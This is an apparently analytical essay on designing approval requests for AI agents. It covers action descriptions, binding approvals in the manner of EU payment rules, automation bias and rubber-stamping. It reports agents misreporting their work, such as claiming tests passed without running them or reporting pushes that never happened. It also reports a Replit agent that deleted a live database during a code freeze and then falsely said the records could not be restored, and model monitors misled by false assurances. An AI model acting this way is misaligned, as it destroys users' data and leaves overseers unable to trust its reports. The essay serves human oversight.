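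For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full trace. A green tick marked requirements the agent had met, a yellow question mark marked those whose status was unknown, and a red cross marked those the evidence contradicted. Each mark linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged four answers with the old trace and four with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

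People who spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new trace design and 271 with the old one. But participants judged only slightly more answers correctly, 37 of 48 compared with 35. The paper's averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. The two extra correct judgements were about good answers, which people had wrongly rejected with the old design.

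When participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new design and 3.64 with the old one. The size of this effect is very uncertain because there were only 11 misses in each condition (the standardised difference was 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88). The effect still deserves attention because a confident approver has less reason to look again.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks were responsible. The researchers added the ticks by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. The ledger took its facts from an independent record and gave no verdict, and ledger users' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than log users' did. The differences in source and verdict could explain the contrasting results, but the participants also had different tasks, with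 one group checking finished answers and the other approving actions. Nobody has yet tested whether ledger users catch a false statement.

### The invoice request, written two ways

A conventional request to send the invoice file might contain only this:

> The agent wants to send an email with the attachment report.csv to the auditor. Allow or deny?

A fuller version would add the facts the user needs to judge it. The details below are invented.

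| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| What you asked for | "Reconcile the supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only." |
| What will happen | The agent will email report.csv to the auditor. The file contains 1,240 rows, which the agent copied from the invoices in step 3. [Open the file] [Open step 3] |
| Where they differ | You asked for totals. The file contains individual invoices and no totals. |
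| Can you undo it? | No. You can't take the file back after the auditor receives it. |
| What the software doesn't know | One column has no heading. It may contain bank account numbers. |
| Your choices | Don't send / Send totals instead / Send this file |

**What you asked for.** The ledger experiment supports this field only in combination with the history, since no group saw the quotation without it. Choosing what to quote may be difficult. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed that people changed their goals after seeing partial results, so the first instruction may be out of date. If the user later wrote that the auditor needed the rows for March, the request should quote that message too.

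**What will happen.** This field has the best evidence. In the ledger experiment, unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 43.3% when the exact arguments were added. Cryptocurrency wallets also ask their owners to sign requests that often appear as code. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) introduces a screen that translates these requests into plain language and adds risk cues. In an experiment with 128 people, those who used it identified risky requests more accurately than those with an ordinary wallet screen, and reported a lower workload. Some of the improvement may have come from the risk cues.

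Where possible, the description should be based on what software has observed. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, gives a model approver a report from a trial run of the command. When the model had to predict the effects from the code instead, it wrongly blocked 61.8% of safe tasks, up from 1.0%, though harm fell from 7.8% to 3.9% of dangerous tasks. The report also needs enough detail. When Wu and colleagues left out the changes to the files' contents, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. These approvers were models, so the results may not apply to people, who read more slowly and get tired.

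**Where they differ.** No experiment has tested this field with approvers. The ledger shows the restriction and the consequence on the same screen but leaves the comparison to the reader, and its users still approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests. Stating the difference might help some of them. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people often missed silent defects but readily recognised faulty work when a check visibly failed.

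Users also tend to expect more serious mistakes to be harder to notice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and expected ease of noticing across 23 kinds of failure, as rated by 73 experienced users. They rated written scenarios, so the result doesn't show what people miss in practice.

The approver may read only this line. If the software misses a difference, an empty field could reassure her just as a green tick would. The field should state facts she can check, such as "the file contains individual invoices". When the software finds no difference, the field should list what the software compared.

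**Can you undo it?** Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether and how the user can reverse an action, because practitioners consider this when they decide. Nobody has tested whether showing it improves their decisions. Reversibility is also harder to judge than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three conditions for restoring things exactly: somebody has a full record of the earlier state, the user can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change, a condition that email fails once it is delivered.

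The request should say how to recover from the action and what would still be lost, for example "You can restore this folder from last night's backup, but you would lose today's changes." It isn't enough that an undo command exists. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased whatever somebody else had added since. In git, undoing a commit in the middle of a merge didn't restore everything. A label such as "reversible" isn't enough either, because it is a matter of judgement. When Sufi rated 148 agent tools with an AI's help, only 75 of the ratings matched the project's own draft labels.

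**The request should show what the software doesn't know.** Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues praised the lists of assumptions and wanted to know what the agent had failed to find. One preferred the specification because the other two summaries conveyed confidence with little reason. These comments suggest that people value this information, but nobody has separately tested how it affects approvals.

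Agents can't be relied on to disclose that their information is incomplete. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes tests in which a tool returned only part of the available records. When the action was reversible, 12 agents went ahead anyway, and 11 of them told the user about the missing records in at most half of those runs. The harness can often detect that a result is incomplete, and it should add that fact to the request. It should include only gaps that could change the decision, because a list of everything unknown would be endless.

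**Your choices.** Some participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to propose an alternative when the agent asked for approval, instead of only accepting or rejecting. A third button, such as "Send totals instead", would let the user correct the agent without starting again. This too is untested in approval requests, and a hurried user might click the button for convenience without reading the request.

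The full request takes longer to read, and some people won't read it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% said they sometimes skim or skip the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Spreading the fields across the screen would make this worse. Eight participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* often missed an agent's actions while switching between panels. The restriction and the consequence should therefore be next to each other, with the log behind a link.

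A harness with enough information to fill in this request would normally have returned it to the agent already. Suppose it did, and the agent came back with a file that contains one total for each of 46 suppliers. The field for differences could read: "You asked for summary totals. The file has a total for each supplier, not a single total for all of them." The software can't determine whether the user considers that a summary, but she can answer in a few seconds.

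## Who should write the request, and what does the approval cover?

The agent could write the line about 46 supplier totals as part of its explanation, or the harness could generate it by counting the rows in the file and filling in a template. Both versions might look identical on the screen. But if the agent has misunderstood the file, its description will be wrong, while the harness will still count 46 rows.

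UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, describes how an agent on the coding platform Replit ran a destructive command on a live database in July 2025, although the user had repeatedly told it to freeze the code. The agent erased records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, then told the user that restoring them was impossible, but restoring them worked. An agent that can be this wrong about whether damage is reversible shouldn't fill in the "Can you undo it?" field.

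### How well agents describe their own work

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared three records of real coding sessions: the plan the agent stated, the log of its tool calls, and its final message to the user. The harness records the log, and the agent writes the other two.

The median session had 59 actions, and the median final message made four claims. On average, the message referred to 9.4% of the actions. A useful summary wouldn't list every action, so the omissions aren't necessarily a fault, but they limit what a reader can learn. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the message alone, it scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The messages left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than when the work went well.

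Some of the agents' claims had no support in the log. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running them. Another reported pushing changes to the server, but the log contained no push. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support for 36. They had chosen the claims to cover a range of verdicts from an automated checker, so these numbers don't show how often agents make unsupported claims.

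The automated checker, a language model, marked 66 of the same 99 claims as supported, including 37 for which the human reader found no support. A stronger model might do better, but harness designers can't assume that a second model will catch the first one's false claims.

Agents also abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. To find out whether the final message then described the plan or the work, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated

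C(report, plan) − C(report, log)

where C is the share of the report's actions that appear in the other record in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but instead reads the file and edits it twice. Its report mentions an edit and a test run. Both match the plan, so the first term is 1. Only the edit matches the log, so the second is 0.5. The result is 0.5, and any positive number means that the report is closer to the plan than to the work.

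The median across 2,327 sessions was zero, but the result rose as agents departed further from their plans (a correlation of 0.55). Part of that correlation is built into the measure. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the result can't be positive. But departing from the plan doesn't guarantee a positive result, and in the sessions with the largest departures, reports usually resembled the plan more than the log.

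These were reports on finished work. An agent describing one command it is about to run has less to leave out, so its description may be more accurate. Even so, 62.6% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they had doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed.

### Using the agent's explanation

The log can show that an agent selected ten branches on the server, but not why. If the agent writes "You asked me to tidy the shared server", the user can see at once that it misunderstood her. The agent's explanation is useful evidence of how it understood the task, even when the explanation is factually wrong.

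The agent's prose can also persuade the overseer to approve something she shouldn't, which is why Anthropic withholds it from auto mode's classifier. A request could reduce this risk by putting the recorded facts first and a short explanation below them, labelled "The agent's reason (not checked)". The agent shouldn't supply any fact that the harness can look up.

Claims about results need different treatment. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest labeling a result as unverified when no recorded action verified it. For example, the request could read: "The agent reports that all tests pass. The log contains no test run." Nobody has tested whether such labels improve approvers' decisions.

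### The precedent in payment law

An accurate description protects the user only if the harness then runs the action she read about. It could run a different one, for instance because something changes while she is deciding. Binding ties her approval to the exact action she reviewed, so nothing else can run under it.

European law already requires a form of binding for online payments. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a payer usually has to prove her identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. This produces an authentication code, which the payment provider may accept only once. For remote payments, Article 5 adds four requirements, known as dynamic linking:

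- The payer is made aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to that amount and payee.
- The code the provider accepts matches the amount and payee she agreed to.
- Any change to either one invalidates the code.

If the price of an €80 train ticket rises to €85 after she approves it, the code no longer works and she has to approve the new price. Providers must also protect the information on her screen from alteration throughout the process.

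The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology. The European Commission (2018) gives one-time passwords and digital signatures as examples in the preamble, and the European Banking Authority has confirmed that the payer's own device doesn't have to compute the code.

A company may pay hundreds of people in one batch. The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* says that the payer should be able to check the list of payees if she wishes, and that the provider should link the code to every payee on it. The code therefore covers every payee even if she reads only a few names.

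Dynamic linking covers less than an agent's user would need, because a payment for the right amount to the right shop can still buy the wrong shoes. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that payments by AI agents in the EU fall under the same authentication rules as other payments. The firm expects disputes to focus on whether the user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it.

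The EU is replacing its payment rules, but the agreed text of the new Payment Services Regulation (Council of the EU, 2026) still requires each remote payment to be linked to a specific amount and payee. For in-person payments that need an internet connection on the payer's device, it also permits other security measures with an identical effect. The European Banking Authority will draft new technical standards, so the details in Article 5 could change. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026, but the regulation was not yet law on 2 November because Parliament still had to vote (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The regulation's measures will apply 18 to 21 months after publication, according to *Ue*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor.

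### Binding an agent's action

UT Austin teaches a similar procedure for agents. Suppose the user is happy with the file of 46 totals, and the agent wants to email it to a company mailing list with five members, the auditor and four colleagues.

| Step | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Writes out the full email without sending it, including the five addresses behind the list's name and the contents of the file |
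| Validate | Checks that the addresses exist and that the agent may email them |
| Compute a fingerprint | Calculates a short code from the complete record |
| Show the content | Displays the addresses and the file, taken from the same record |
| Record the decision | Saves the fingerprint, the approver's identity, the time, an expiry time and a single-use number |
| Check for changes | Looks up the list again and recalculates the fingerprint |
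| Run once | Marks the approval as used and sends the email |
| Keep a receipt | Saves the approval with the mail server's message number and the addresses it accepted |

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a code of fixed length. Changing one letter of the email produces a different code. The software compares the codes, but a person can't tell from a code what the email says, so the user has to see the content itself.

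Suppose she approves the email at 10:00 and it waits in a queue. At 10:03, a colleague adds an outside consultant to the mailing list. At 10:05, the harness looks up the list again and finds six addresses. The fingerprints don't match, so it doesn't send the email. If the record had contained only the list's name, the fingerprints would have matched and the consultant would have received the totals.

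The harness can then show her a shorter question: "After you approved this email, someone added an outside consultant to the list. Send it to all six people, only the original five, or nobody?" The version she chooses gets its own fingerprint and approval.

In UT Austin's example, an unused approval expires after 15 minutes. Each approval also has a single-use number, so it can't be used to send the email twice. If the connection fails partway through, the harness should check whether the email went out before asking for permission to try again.

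Designers also have to decide which facts an approval depends on. UT Austin gives students the case of an agent that is about to publish grades for 120 people when one score changes. The scores are part of what the teacher approved, so she should see the change. But if an approval depends on irrelevant facts, users will get needless requests. Suppose colleagues add work to a project's main version at random, once every ten minutes on average, and a user takes five minutes to approve the deletion of ten old branches. If her approval also depended on the main version staying the same, about 39% of such approvals would be void by the time she answered (1 − e^−0.5). Her approval should depend on the names of the ten branches and the latest work on each, because a change to any of these could affect her answer.

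Even a check just before the action leaves a brief gap in which something can change. Some systems can close the gap by checking and acting in one operation. Git, for example, can reject the deletion of a remote branch if somebody has pushed commits to it since the harness last checked.

### How far an approval reaches

Asking for a new approval every time would bring back the stream of requests that wears out overseers' attention. Payment law allows broader approvals under certain conditions.

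| What the approval covers | Condition in payment law | A similar approval for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| One payment | Same amount and payee, used once | Send this file to these five people |
| A series | Same amount and payee each time | Send the monthly totals to the same five people |
| A class of payees | The payer has put them on a trusted list | Email anyone on a list the user has approved |
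| Small payments | At most €30 each, with a limit on their running total or number | Make small purchases until they reach a set total |

In each of the last three cases, the payment provider is allowed but not required to skip the usual authentication. The payer must authenticate to create or change the trusted list. Coding agents often make broad permission much easier to give by putting "don't ask again" beside the ordinary "yes". A separate screen for lasting permissions would make it clearer that the user is deciding about more than the current action.

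The new EU regulation would also allow recurring bank transfers of varying amounts, provided the payer has agreed in advance to the circumstances in which the amounts can vary. An agent's standing approval could work the same way, for example by allowing a cloud bill to rise with the number of customers. For an agent with a £100 budget, the law firm Pinsent Masons asks separately whether the user authorised spending up to that limit and whether each purchase stayed within it. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI similarly recommends comparing each call's target, arguments, account and timing with the approved scope.

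Some coding agents also offer approval for a whole session. This is convenient, but a session can outlast the task the user had in mind. Permission she gave in the morning to email test results may still apply in the afternoon, when the agent is working on payroll. An approval that ends with the task would better match what she agreed to, if the harness can tell when the task has ended.

Plan approval is meant to cover a whole approach, yet agents abandon more than a quarter of their planned steps. The harness shouldn't request approval for every departure, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that these departures didn't predict whether developers later had to change the code. An agent can read an extra file without asking, but it needs a new approval to send an email that the plan didn't mention.

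### What a refusal covers

Suppose the user refuses to let the agent send the email to all six people. She may object to the consultant, the file, the timing or the whole idea, and the agent can't tell which from a "no". If it then posts the same file in a chat room that the consultant can read, it may have done what she was trying to prevent.

An approval should cover only the exact action shown, but a refusal, like any other prohibition, should cover the result. If refusing an email blocked only that exact text, the agent could change one word and ask again. The request can let the user specify what they are refusing, with choices such as "try another way", "don't share this file with these people by any method" and "not yet".

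If she gives no reason for refusing, the harness should treat the result as ruled out for the rest of the task. That will sometimes block an alternative she would have accepted, but the agent can ask about it. The opposite assumption could lead to the harm she refused to allow.

UT Austin recommends that a blocked action return the reason, the current state and a proposed next action that the agent has prepared but not run. Here, the agent might ask, "May I send the totals to the auditor alone?"

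Salerno and colleagues want a user's limits to still apply when an agent changes its plan. The harness should therefore store a user's refusal as a rule. The user should be able to see and remove the rule, because a refusal that meant "not before Friday's release" no longer applies on Monday.

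## Does hearing that checks have passed make approvers less careful?

Suppose a harness asks the user to approve deleting old branches from the server and adds "All checks passed". The message is true, because the branches exist, her account may delete them and the number is within the limit. But she meant only her local branches. If she takes the message to mean that the deletion is fine, she may approve it without thinking about which branches she meant. The main objection to pre-validation is that, although the checks stop malformed and forbidden actions, they could make people less careful about intent, which the checks don't cover.

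### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the lack of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. It can cause omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite evidence against it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could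 be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed the wrong instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six (65%). But they still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without the aid.

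The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Telling approvers that the checks are imperfect may therefore do little to make them look for themselves.

Researchers often attribute such errors to complacency, a feeling that all is well, which keeps people from examining the evidence carefully. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, think this is too simple. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and found that it led some specialists to make more errors on some cases, even when they distrusted it. One possible reason is that a specialist who would have acted on a mild suspicion waits to see whether the software marks the area, and drops the suspicion if it doesn't.

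An approver could do the same with a mild doubt about the shared server. Whether she should depends on what the software could have found. A passed check multiplies the odds that she wants the action by

P(pass if she wants it) / P(pass if she doesn't)

A deletion on the server passes the sanity checks whether or not the approver meant the server, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result should not change her doubt. But she may take "All checks passed" as evidence that the deletion is what she intended.

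### Doctors with wrong advice

Recent experiments with doctors give some idea of how strongly wrong advice can affect trained people. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. All had 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free suggestions.

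According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of each group consulted the suggestions. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about twice the average gap. The other group had good advice, so the trial doesn't show whether the wrong suggestions made physicians do worse than they would have alone.

Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect in a study of mammograms, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3%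 and 45.5%. An approver can come to trust a harness's checks in the same way, since she may see hundreds of correct results before one misleads her.

People may agree with a wrong suggestion because they would have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), software suggested diagnoses in 260 consultations with simulated patients, but doctors could see the suggestions in only some. When the software was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not. The study had only 13 doctors, and the difference could be due to chance (P = .09).

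Supporting evidence can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw a model's answer with citations and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the physicians abandoned 23 right answers while correcting 110 wrong ones.

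When the physician had been right and the model wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The study didn't assign supportive citations at random, and they may have appeared more often with harder questions. Still, a row of passed checks, like a citation, could make a proposal look well supported.

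Other results are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment and those of doctors who didn't, though the trial didn't deliberately include wrong assessments. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, covers 13 studies that separated right advice from wrong. Wrong advice often lowered performance, but experts and people with more confidence in themselves were less likely to follow it. Users are experts on their own intentions, which might protect them if they stop to consider what they intended.

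The doctors all received advice on the question they had to answer. An approver who reads "All checks passed" has to answer a different question from the one the checks covered, so the message could have a weaker effect.

### Has anyone tested a "checks passed" label?

A direct test would give two groups the same approval requests, show only one group a "checks passed" label, and count the unwanted actions each group approved. No known experiment has done this, for agents or for code review. This is surprising, because code reviewers have worked with such labels for years. Many projects use continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests each proposed change and shows reviewers whether it passed.

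Records from those projects are hard to interpret. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018) found that reviewers were more likely to join the review of a change after it had passed, and suggests that passing may make them more confident in reviewing the code. They may also wait for the result before spending time on a change. *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (2023) cites a finding that developers discuss changes less after a project introduces automated builds. This could mean they take less care, or that the tests had already caught the trivial problems.

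Developers disagree about whether automated checks change how reviewers work. In a survey for *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023), some said the checks help reviewers concentrate on a change's logic, security and design, which is the aim of pre-validation. Another thought the checks made no difference, because reviewers get only "one bit of information" from them and still have to read the code carefully. But these answers describe what reviewers do or ought to do, and reviewers who had become careless might not know it.

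*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites a study in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automated tests of separate parts of a program. This is the mistake the objection predicts, but the finding doesn't show whether the developers would have read the code more carefully without the tests.

The closest controlled evidence comes from language models. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to look for security flaws in C and C++ functions and gave them notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present. Compared with true notes about the same operations, these lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised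 it, because the models searched for the check and found it.

People may not behave like the models. The false notes were wrong about the flaw itself, while a "checks passed" label is usually true but irrelevant to intent. The result applies more directly to a harness that uses a model to review actions, since that model may accept a wrong "passed" without checking it. Instructions to be sceptical didn't reliably help. In another test, the model first checked each note against the code in a separate request, then saw which notes were false when it did the review. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. The gain for a second model was smaller and could have been chance.

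### Rare bad requests

Pre-validation may also make approvers less careful, even without a label saying that checks have passed, because it makes bad requests rarer. In laboratory searches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Researchers have found the same effect with baggage X-rays and phishing emails. When people seldom find anything, they tend to stop looking sooner or to want stronger evidence before they report a target. The browser game fits this pattern, because threats were common and players caught most of the obvious ones, although they had also been warned.

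How rare bad requests become depends on what the software filters out. Take 1,000 requests, of which 10 are bad.

| What the software does | Requests left for the person | Bad requests among them | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Blocks 8 bad requests | 992 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Blocks 8 bad requests and allows 900 good ones without asking | 92 | 2 | 2.2% |

If the software only blocks requests, the approver answers almost as many as before, and only one in 496 is bad. If it also allows 900 good requests without asking, she answers 92, and one in 46 is bad. A harness that adds checks should therefore also stop asking about actions that are clearly safe.

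Doing so is also risky, because the two bad requests have passed every check and may look much like the good ones. If the software mistakenly allows one, that action runs without review, and the approver is left with one bad request among 91 (1.1%).

A higher share of bad requests may not be enough to make people careful. In Yan's experiment, most of the requests that reached the model-review group were overreaching, and people still approved nearly half of the overreaching requests.

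The objection also has to be weighed against what the filter stops. Let q be the share of bad requests that software blocks, c₀ the approver's catch rate without pre-validation, and c₁ her catch rate with it. Pre-validation lets more bad requests through than before only if

(1 − q)(1 − c₁) > 1 − c₀

In the table, q is 80%, so even if the approver stopped checking altogether (c₁ = 0), only two of the ten bad requests would get through. To do as well without the software, she would have to catch at least eight, a far higher rate than Anthropic's testers managed.

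The result can be different if most bad requests are wrong only because the user didn't want them. Suppose the software blocks just two of the ten, and without it an approver would have caught half of all ten and let five through. If the checks reduce her catch rate to 30%, she lets through an average of 5.6 of the remaining eight, which is slightly worse than having no pre-validation. In this example, pre-validation does harm only if her catch rate falls below 37.5%. Nobody has measured how far it does fall. The risk is greatest when the checks block few of the bad requests, because a small loss of care can then cancel the benefit.

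### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to leave out "All checks passed". If a harness shows people only requests that have passed, the label appears on every request and can't help an approver tell them apart. Leaving it out won't prevent omission errors, though, because an approver who knows about the checks may still take the lack of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong.

The request can instead include what the software couldn't check, as the fuller invoice request did. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that general warnings about possible errors have weak and mixed effects, while explicit statements that no source data exist have changed people's behaviour. "The software couldn't check whether you meant the shared server" is therefore more promising than "Please review carefully". The statement should also vary with the action, because people would soon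 stop reading the same disclaimer every time.

A harness could show its findings without adding "Recommended: approve". This would remove the instruction that leads to commission errors, but also the benefit of good advice. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues gained far more from the model's answers than they lost, because the model was often right where they were wrong. The software often has better information than the approver on questions of fact, so she should see its findings. It usually has less information than she does about what she wants, so little is lost by withholding a recommendation on that.

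In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Liu and Gao, people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) notes that engaging with the task first takes more effort, and there is some evidence that people dislike systems that require this.

A medical trial found no advantage in judging a case before seeing a model's diagnosis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 American clinicians to see the model's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Those who judged first scored 82% overall and those who saw the model's answer first scored 85%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the second group did 8.9% better. The model scored 87% by itself and its advice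 wasn't deliberately wrong, so deferring to it usually helped. The trial can't show what would happen with bad advice.

The trial also showed that the clinician's answer influenced the model, which was supposed to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician answered first, and 3% of the time when the model did. A harness that asks the approver for her view before getting a second opinion from a model should withhold her answer from the model until it has given its own.

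The harness could ask the user "Which branches do you want to remove?" before showing the agent's list for approval. If she answers "the old ones on my laptop", software can detect any mismatch with the list without relying on her to notice it. This is untested, and it would suit only a few serious actions because typing an answer takes longer than clicking "yes".

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check independently. Liu and Gao cite a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues as evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. With a message such as "13 branches verified", the approver has to trust the software. If the request shows the author and last change beside each branch name, she can spot a colleague's work at a glance.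 The details have to help her find mistakes, though. In the studies of Magentic-UI, a better-organised trace made people more confident without helping them catch more errors.

Training and a second approver seem less useful against omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. They also found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Two approvers may therefore not check a request independently, particularly if both have heard that the software found nothing wrong.

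### Do overseers lose the skills they need?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that approvers may lose the ability to catch a bad request, as well as failing to use it. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a system takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, so she is least prepared when the system fails. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" because, they argue, using AI agents weakens critical thinking and expertise in the same way.

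The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as successes when they train agents, the training will reward whatever a tired approver accepts most readily, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Later agents would then produce more of these, making careful review even harder. This is a reasonable warning about using approval data, but the paper presents no evidence that it has happened.

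The evidence for lost skill is indirect. It includes research on other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts of struggling to stay engaged, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Brain activity during essay writing is very different from the ability to catch a bad command months later. Much of the other evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, not people who supervise an agent. A direct test would follow approvers for months and compare their catch rates with those of similar people who kept doing the work themselves. The paper has no experiment of its own and offers no such comparison.

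In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people with more experience of AI agents did no worse at fixing silent defects. This is weak evidence against the claim, because the study was small and didn't follow anyone over time.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while keeping track of a longer plan. This explains why supervising an agent is harder, but not why people couldn't get better at it with practice.

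Lost skill would affect the two kinds of question differently. A developer who has forgotten how git works can use software to check whether a branch exists, and she can still know that she wants to keep her colleagues' work. But unless she understands that deleting a remote branch could destroy that work, she may approve a deletion she would never have wanted. If she has stopped following the project, she may also have no opinion about which branches matter.

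Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement. They also recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they keep the expertise to evaluate it. For example, someone who approves branch deletions could clean up a repository by hand every few weeks.

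## How can a real review be told from a rubber stamp?

Regular practice may keep an approver capable of judging a request, but she can still click "yes" without reading it. Rubber-stamping means approving a request without a review that could have led to refusal. Lawmakers worry that employees will rubber-stamp decisions made by software, and several laws now set out what a reviewer needs.

### What the law requires

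Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit, so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

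Most of these duties concern what an overseer is able to do, so a system could satisfy them even if the overseer approves everything. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since training about it didn't reduce omission errors in research by Skitka and colleagues.

The duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for uses such as employment and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. A coding agent that tidies branches isn't normally a high-risk system, so Article 14 won't cover most developers' approval requests, though the people who design those requests can still use its criteria.

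The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. A company could try to escape the restriction by having an employee click "confirm", so regulators had to decide when human involvement counts. In 2019 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, summed up the European and British guidance as saying that reviewers must weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, must not apply it routinely, and need the "authority and competence" to go against it.

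The EU's Court of Justice took this further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender makes the final choice.

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act's test for the intelligence services is much weaker, and counts a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Approving a request unread would pass the weaker test, because the approver could have refused, but it should fail the stronger one.

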